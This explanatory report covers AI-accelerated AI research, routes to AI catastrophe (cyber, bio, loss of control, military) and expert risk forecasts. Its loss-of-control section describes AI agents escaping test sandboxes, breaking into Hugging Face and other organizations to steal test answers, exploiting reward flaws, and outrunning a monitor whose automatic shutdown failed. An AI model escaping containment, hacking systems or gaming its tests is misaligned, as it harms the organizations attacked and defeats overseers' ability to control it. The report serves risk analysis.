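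Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

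The limit to "well-specified tasks" is also important, because AI does much better when a computer can easily check its answers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times longer than on METR's set of tasks. Redwood had expected it to be only about four times longer. The horizon on a random selection of AI companies' internal tasks is two or three times shorter than on METR's set, though Redwood says this gap doesn't seem to be growing quickly. Together, these figures imply a gap of 40 to 60 times between the tasks that suit AI best and the ordinary work of an AI company.

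### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training computation. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, overall growth speeds up by less. If algorithms normally provide half of all growth, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast to double the overall rate. If they normally provide two thirds, it has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

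Algorithmic progress depends in turn on researchers' labor and on the computing power they have for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, doubling the speed of progress takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Keeping up the faster pace also takes more labor over time, because researchers use up the easy ideas. Cotra's final estimate is that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff suggest about twelvefold.

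Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had assumed an uplift of only 2x. Using 10x instead in the August formula leaves just over one doubling, or about five months. The comparison is rough, because Cotra's figure covers all research labor and Kokotajlo's covers only coding, but it shows how much the news from Anthropic could change a forecast.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) questions the assumption that experiment compute stayed the same. Tadepalli agrees that METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as a major cause of the acceleration, but thinks that extra compute for experiments probably drove some of it. In Cotra's formula, if algorithmic progress is three times as fast and experiment compute is twice what the old trend would have provided, labor needs to be only 4.5 times as productive, instead of nine. Progress that depends on buying more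 computers is also harder to accelerate further, because companies have to build data centers and wait for chips. METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration counts against Tadepalli's explanation, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

A simpler problem with self-reported productivity is that more output may not mean proportionally more useful work. Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in the amount of code it produces, and Thomas Kwa of METR used this to estimate how much more productive its researchers had become. A commenter on Kwa's estimate described a workplace where people now tested more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. If coding took half of a researcher's time and the other half was a strict bottleneck, no improvement in coding could more than double useful output. If code output still rose eightfold, much of that code would be of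 little use. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accepted the estimate.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under the version in force since July 2026, as Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes *or expects* progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, has to be a plausible cause of the speedup.

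In early November, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus for a planned share sale that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. On November 10, it amended the prospectus to say it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

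In a safety document published a day earlier for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold but was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Cotra thought METR's evidence already showed that the threshold had been crossed, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had crossed it.

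Anthropic's statement is therefore a forecast by a company with unusually good information. It adds less to METR's estimate than a second measurement would, but it shows that Anthropic itself expects AI to at least double the pace of its progress.

### Could it happen in 2027?

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within a week of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the use of AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November.

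All the forecasters now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

Several rough methods pointed to similar dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

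- Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gave July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research work AI had automated gave late 2027.
- Extending staff's reports of how much AI sped up their work gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the August model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027.

These methods share much of their evidence. Most rely on data from one company, and several use either staff reports or METR's estimate. The February date also comes from a model that had just made a large error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They called the analysis highly preliminary and published it quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They thought any mistakes were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

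Christiano has also moved far from the nearly flat forecast he gave in 2023. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he told Patel in an interview that November that very rapid progress could come soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but thinks forecasters have since changed their predictions too much. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, and its findings don't show that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become superhuman at everything else. People who expect a long wait often accept that AI research will be automated but think progress in other fields will depend on data that AI companies must collect from the outside world. An AI can test a new training method on a computer within hours or days, but it may have to wait months to learn whether a drug works or a business plan succeeds.

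The AI Futures Project's model assumes that further AI research is what takes AI from superhuman AI research to expert-level ability in every field, so METR's evidence brings both dates forward. If Tadepalli is right, that evidence should mainly affect the date of superhuman AI research. A catastrophe could still come before AI reaches expert level in every field, if AI that excels at coding and AI research but not at everything else is already dangerous enough.

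## What could cause a catastrophe within a few years?

A catastrophe here means at least 1 million deaths. AI that excels at coding but little else could still do serious harm, because power grids, hospitals and banks run on computers. This makes cyberattacks the most direct route from today's models to a catastrophe. The other main routes are biological weapons, loss of control, and failures of AI in military or other critical systems. Each route requires several things to go wrong in sequence, and AI is much better at some of these steps than others.

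The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, is the broadest assessment of these routes. It covers cyberattacks, biology and loss of control but has no chapter on military AI. It was published in February, before most of the year's evidence on cyberattacks and loss of control appeared.

### Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

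To kill many people through computers, an attacker has to find weaknesses, break into a network, reach the machines that control physical equipment and disable that equipment. The attacker then has to keep it disabled long enough for people to die without it.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far AI gets through the early steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

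Claude Mythos failed a second simulation, which included industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network simulation in 6 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

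With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. Completing a simulation that no model had completed before is better evidence of progress. Even a 30% success rate would be high for an attacker who can keep trying, since they would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

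On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. AISI's simulations had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was given access to the network, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Later evidence suggests that AI can now get past strong defenses. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the live systems of another technology company, as described below. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the company's new model, Astra, its first "Critical" rating for cyber capability. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

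The last steps of a cyberattack are the hardest to complete at scale. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but staff restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide, and companies rebuilt their systems over the following weeks. To kill a million people, an attack would probably have to stop power or water across a large region for weeks, at many sites with different equipment, while engineers worked to restore them.

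Somebody would also have to want that outcome. Governments that could attempt it usually fear retaliation, and most criminals want to be paid. AI could weaken this protection by doing the work of a large team of experts, which would let a much smaller group attack many sites at once.

The same skills help defenders. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in a controlled setting, but leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window", a brief and possibly temporary period in which AI favors defense. OpenAI sells AI to defenders, so it has an interest in this view. The claim is plausible while a few companies control access to the best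 models. But defenders also have to install each fix, and hospitals and water utilities often run old software that they are slow to update.

### Biological weapons

To carry out a biological attack, someone must choose a pathogen, get the materials, produce the pathogen in a laboratory and release it so that it infects many people. AI can help with the reading, planning and problem-solving, but a person still has to obtain equipment, do the physical work and avoid discovery.

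A lack of practical skill has stopped well-funded groups before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. It turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It is still unclear how much of the missing skill an AI model can supply.

Studies of novices get different results depending on what they measure. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by giving people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the same year, found that novices with AI models and the internet were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory protocol for recreating a virus as novices with only the internet.

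The benefit was much smaller when novices had to do the laboratory work themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models completed the core series (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

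So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against a tenfold improvement on a typical task than against a doubling.

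The studies suggest that models from 2025 helped novices a lot on written tasks but at most modestly in the lab. Newer models are better at diagnosing failed experiments, and people are more used to working with them, so repeating the trial might give a different result. Trained biologists are also a concern, because they already have the practical skill and AI might help them with parts of the work outside their specialty.

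Some AI companies acted before this evidence was available. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic, for example, said in May 2025 that it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's danger threshold, though it had not established that the model had done so. The safeguards show that the companies had become less confident their models were safe, which is weaker evidence of danger than a demonstration that a novice could succeed.

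*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that AI's relationship with biological research changed fundamentally between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report. That fits what models can explain, but the 2026 edition is more cautious about the consequences. It finds that AI can give laboratory instructions and help with troubleshooting, but that practical barriers make the real-world effect very uncertain, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*.

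Specialized AI tools trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, add to the uncertainty. Many are useful mainly to people with scientific training. The report estimates that 23% of the highest-performing tools have potential for misuse, according to a briefing by Fattahi (2026).

The biggest difference between a biological attack and a cyberattack is the possible scale. A pathogen that spreads from person to person can keep reaching new victims without further action by the attacker. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. A biological attack could fail or kill only a few people, but one success with a sufficiently contagious and lethal pathogen could pass the threshold of 1 million deaths.

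### Loss of control

For AI to escape human control and cause a catastrophe, it would have to do several things that people did not intend:

- pursue an aim in ways its developers have not authorized
- get past the barriers around it
- keep running, or keep copies of itself running, after people notice
- gain enough power over computers, money, people or machines to do harm on a large scale

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly did the first two during their developers' own tests and training.

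The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

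OpenAI published a technical report in August with more details of the damage. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and taken full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained passwords or similar credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. They also reached the systems of a Modal Labs customer. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets.

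OpenAI had missed earlier chances to step in. An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission about a month before a security tool raised an alert on June 27. On-call staff investigated that alert and decided the test didn't need to stop.

Other developers then disclosed their own incidents. At the end of July, Anthropic said its models had hacked three organizations during tests, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). The headline's word "escaped" is too strong. Anthropic had mistakenly given the models internet access, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so they had no barrier to break through, although nobody had authorized the hacking.

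In early August, AISI and OpenAI disclosed more cases on the same day. One agent had faked identities to plant malicious software and another had broken into a real website, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's agents ran on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). They took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), which also counts five cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta reached outside organizations.

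In June, an OpenAI agent also got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. In the United States, agents collected Census Bureau data without authorization and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The incidents do not seem to have exposed any nonpublic information, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The evaluator Transluce also reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

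The known harm from all these incidents is stolen credentials and data, lost work, and the cost of investigating and repairing systems. None of the accounts describes an injury or lasting damage to a public service.

### How OpenAI paused its work

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on research tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let some of the work resume under tighter controls. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behavior) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI said the two main reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might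 reach the company's Critical threshold.

The company added a monitoring system that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. If the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

That arrangement failed on September 20, when an internal research model with restricted access found a way to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

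OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It abandoned the training run for the model involved and planned to start again with better alignment. It announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing the incidents on US government websites. Condon reports that OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

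### How close the incidents came to a real loss of control

The Hugging Face case is less alarming than a similar break-in by a model in ordinary use would be, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the model's refusals and told it to look for advanced attacks. OpenAI also thinks the models were narrowly focused on solving the test, and it has not described any attempt to seize power.

However, a hacking test can't explain all the cases. The September model was answering a research question. In another incident, a model trying to cheat on a mathematical proof published a researcher's private access token online. OpenAI also found that its training may have accidentally taught some of this behavior, because models sometimes earned rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment. More capable models trained the same way could become better at it.

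The incidents fell well short of the last two steps. People detected and stopped the agents. To survive attempts to shut it down, an AI would have to copy its weights to computers its developer doesn't control, pay for or steal the large amount of computing power a frontier model needs, and stay hidden while many organizations searched for it. It would then need a way to cause mass harm, perhaps through one of the other three routes.

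Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in February that existing AI was not capable of causing this kind of loss of control. They also found that it was improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation, a point that heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* repeats. The summer's incidents are evidence that AI is getting better at escaping barriers faster than at staying independent afterwards. The report also found that models can increasingly tell tests from real use, so developers may miss a dangerous ability before release.

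Automating AI research could bring the missing steps closer. An AI that does most of a company's research would already have access to its computers and code, and would help to train and monitor its successors, so it might not need to escape. Forecasts of automated research in 2027 therefore matter much more for loss of control than for an attack that a person could carry out with existing models.

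### Failures in military and other critical systems

An AI that is neither hostile nor very capable can still contribute to a disaster if people give it an important enough job. For that to happen, a government or company has to put AI into a dangerous system, the AI has to make an error that people accept or notice too late, and the error has to lead to mass harm. How soon this could happen therefore depends more on what institutions choose to automate than on how fast the best models improve.

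False alarms in nuclear warning systems show how a catastrophe could happen. In November 1979, American computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In both cases, people compared the warning with other evidence or with what they expected a real attack to look like.

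AI could make warnings of a nuclear attack more accurate by combining data from many sensors. It could also make a rare error more persuasive by giving commanders one confident assessment instead of several separate sources. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement doesn't cover how far the person making that decision may rely on AI for the facts.

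Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion, mostly through famine after soot blocked sunlight. AI would be one of many possible causes of such a war, and nobody has measured how much it adds to the chance of one.

Civilian failures are more likely to be reversible. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Neither AI nor an attacker was involved, and most organizations recovered within days. If many utilities or hospitals relied on one AI model, a fault in it could likewise disrupt them all at once.

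The evidence for this route is weaker than for the other three because it is mostly comparisons with older technology. The 2026 agent incidents are more direct evidence. An agent that broke rules to finish a task did limited damage in a test, but the same tendency could be lethal in software that controls weapons or a power grid.

### The nearest routes and the largest

The table compares the four routes using the evidence above. The timings are rough judgments about what is possible given that evidence, and forecasters' odds for each route vary widely.

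| Route | How soon it could cause serious harm | What still limits it | Possible scale | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Now | Defenders, repairs, and an attacker willing to cause mass deaths | Usually economic damage; a million deaths would take a long regional breakdown | Mostly, over days or months |
| Biological weapons | Within a few years, possibly with existing models | Laboratory skill, materials and secrecy | From no deaths to many millions | No, once a contagious pathogen spreads widely, though medicine could limit it |
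| Loss of control | Limited incidents have happened; a lasting escape needs further progress | Ability to survive discovery and gain power | Up to the permanent loss of humanity's future | Yes while people can still shut the AI down, and by definition not afterwards |
| Military and other critical systems | Whenever institutions rely on AI enough | Human checks and the choice of what to automate | From local accidents to billions of deaths in a nuclear war | Often for civilian failures, but not for a nuclear war |

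A first serious disaster is most likely to come from a cyberattack, because AI can already do most of the technical work. It would probably kill far fewer than 1 million people. Of the attacks a small group could carry out, a biological one could most plausibly kill more than 1 million, since a pathogen, once released, could spread without further help from AI.

An existential catastrophe is much harder to cause. Even after a very destructive cyberattack, people would be able to rebuild. A pandemic or nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity, but to cause extinction it would also have to kill survivors in remote places and those who had isolated themselves or stored food. Losing control of AI, however, could be existential without killing everyone.

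An AI takeover, the route with the worst possible outcome, is therefore also the one that needs the most further progress in AI. If AI matches top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028, which the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought about as likely as not, the capabilities needed for a takeover could follow within a year or two of the first serious cyber disaster. If Tadepalli is right that progress outside AI research will be much slower, cyberattacks and biological weapons could remain the main dangers for the rest of the decade.

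The routes can also combine. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a military network might look like the start of a war, and an AI that escaped control could threaten a biological attack to stop people from shutting it down. A disaster that begins well below the existential level could grow, especially if governments had only minutes or hours to work out its cause.

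## What probabilities do experts and forecasters give?

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 2030 range from less than 0.1% to more than 20%. All of them are judgments, and much of the spread comes from differences in the questions. Some researchers asked about the death of a tenth of humanity, and others about any event that costs $100 billion. Some also told respondents to assume that AI would advance very quickly.

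### The LEAP panel

The most precisely worded recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes AI scientists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the experts' forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

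In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The forecasters answered once for a world of slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. They answered again for a world of rapid progress, in which AI by then matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

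- by 2030: 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid progress
- by 2050: 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid progress
- by 2100: 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is accurate for 2050 and 2100. By 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, so the speed of progress affects the early risk most.

Both sets of answers assume a particular pace of progress, so neither is an overall forecast of the risk. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress the other 75% would put the risk by 2030 at about 0.3%, with four fifths of that coming from the rapid case. The labels "rapid" and "slow" are also relative. A critic of the scenarios LEAP used in 2025 thought even the slowest one described something close to AGI by the end of 2030.

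The rapid figures imply a hazard rate of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. They show no early peak, with a year before 2030 about as dangerous as a year in the 2040s.

That pattern is surprising if AI overtakes people by 2030, since one might expect the danger to be greatest around then. But the dates are too far apart to rule out a peak in the early 2030s. If all the risk between 2030 and 2050 fell in the first five years, the hazard rate would be about 0.8% a year then and zero for the next fifteen. The medians also come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert holds all three views.

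Even a 1% risk by 2030 of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity amounts to at least 8 million expected deaths. The experts also thought that AI would be the main source of such risk if progress is rapid. They put the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%.

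### A much smaller disaster

LEAP's experts and superforecasters think a lesser disaster is likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave 35%.

The experts also estimated that, if such an event happens at all, there is a 25% chance it will happen by 2031 and a 50% chance it will happen by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives an overall chance of about 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The hazard rate is about 3% a year until 2031, 5% a year from then until 2035, and 4% a year from then until 2050. These figures are approximations because the product of two medians is not necessarily the median of the products.

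Many plane crashes kill more than fifty people, so most events that met this threshold would fall far short of a catastrophe. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, with military systems the next most common answer. They thought deliberate use of AI as a weapon was less likely.

LEAP has not published a forecast for an event that kills 1 million people. The closest forecasts concern biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's baseline was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a team of expert virologists at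 solving laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted strong safeguards. At 1.5% a year, the risk over five years would be about 7%.

### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports far more alarming numbers, based on a survey of 272 AI risk experts from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. It ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

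The experts considered 24 categories of risk over the next five years, but each rated only the categories they knew about. For each category, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues then averaged the answers.

If organizations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, 18 of the 24 categories had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. The highest estimate was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 17% to 26%), for dangerous capabilities. This category covers AI abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deceiving people, developing weapons or self-copying. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21%. Both estimates fell to about 12% if organizations and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, but every category stayed at 5% or more.

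These percentages can't be combined into an overall probability without knowing how the risks are correlated. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the catastrophes always happened together, the chance would be no higher than that of the most likely one, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the overall probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

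### Why the Delphi figures are so much higher

The Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe from one category of AI risk at 21.5% by late 2030, while LEAP's median expert put the chance from AI as a whole at 1% by 2030, even with rapid progress. The estimates differ mainly because the two groups defined catastrophe differently. The Delphi study counted any outcome that killed more than 1 million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable but less tangible damage, such as a global collapse of democracy or a total loss of privacy.

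An expert could therefore give a 20% chance of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die. Losses of $100 billion are also plausible. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expected that figure to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress was rapid. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than that every year.

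LEAP's question about a smaller disaster allows a rough comparison with the Delphi study, since both use a $100 billion threshold. The LEAP panel gave this disaster a 15% chance by 2031, which is much closer to the Delphi figure than the 1% it gave for the death of a tenth of humanity. The 15% is still lower than the Delphi figure, even though LEAP's question also counted any event with 50 deaths and covered every way AI might cause one, both of which should have made its figure higher.

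Part of the remaining gap could come from how answers are averaged. If nine experts say 1% and the tenth says 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is almost 10%. Surveys about AI often have a few very high answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for example, AI researchers' median estimate was 5% and their mean was about 14% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years.

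The choice of experts probably matters too. The Delphi group consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had put themselves forward, and each rated the dangers they had chosen to work on. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists have often given much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters have.

The format may have raised the numbers further. In experiments published in 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people who divide probability among a list of options lean toward equal shares. With five levels of harm, an equal share is 20%, so this tendency could help explain why no level fell below 5%, even with precautions in place.

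These differences could plausibly explain the whole gap, but nobody can tell how much each contributed, because the experts didn't give a separate probability for 1 million deaths. The study is reasonable evidence that specialists expect very serious harm of some kind by 2030, but it provides little evidence about the chance of mass deaths.

*Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), the University of Queensland's publicity for the study, gives a chance of 10% or higher that AI will kill over a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or destroy democracy and civil rights worldwide. This is accurate because the figure is the chance of at least one of these outcomes, but a reader could easily think that experts gave a 10% chance of a million deaths.

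### AI safety leaders

People who work on preventing AI catastrophes give some of the highest long-run figures. In February 2026, organizers surveyed attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

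The question covered every cause, not only AI, and respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. They thought a future with permanent disempowerment might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

The organizers did not ask how much of the risk came early, but the answers allow a rough estimate. If a 25% risk were spread evenly over the rest of the century, about 2% would fall by the end of 2030. The median respondent also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030. If the 25% risk took effect as soon as AGI arrived, the early risk would be about 6%. Both estimates are well above LEAP's, but they include permanent disempowerment, which could happen without killing a tenth of humanity.

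The summit's attendees are a poor sample of expert opinion. The organizers invited people who work on existential risk, and most people choose that work because they already think the risk is high. One AI safety researcher who commented on the results thought the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. Some attendees may also have read one another's memos before answering. People who expect AGI to take many decades are less likely to join the field, so the forecasts of its arrival are probably biased toward early dates.

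The safety leaders' median date for AGI was 2033, much earlier than LEAP's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median date if that happened was 2050, which implies about a 40% chance by then. The safety leaders expected AGI sooner even though their definition was harder to meet in one respect, since it included physical jobs, unlike LEAP's.

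Under LEAP's rapid scenario, in which AI matches the best humans by 2030, the median expert still gave only a 10% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The two groups' risk estimates therefore seem to differ because they disagree about how dangerous such AI would be, as well as about when it will arrive.

### Individual forecasts

Few prominent people attach a near date to their probabilities. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, did so in a 2026 forum comment, putting the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. That averages about 4% a year, roughly 20 times the annual risk implied by LEAP's rapid scenario.

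Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague, guessed that a takeover would, on average, kill about half of the people alive at the time, and would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. Shlegeris said he mostly agreed. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that eventually causes extinction.

In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern AI, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%. That averages about 0.4% to 0.7% a year.

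In April 2023, six months before he wrote about a catastrophe "surprisingly soon", Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the creation of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. He counted both from the arrival of powerful AI, so neither figure shows how much of the risk he expected before 2030.

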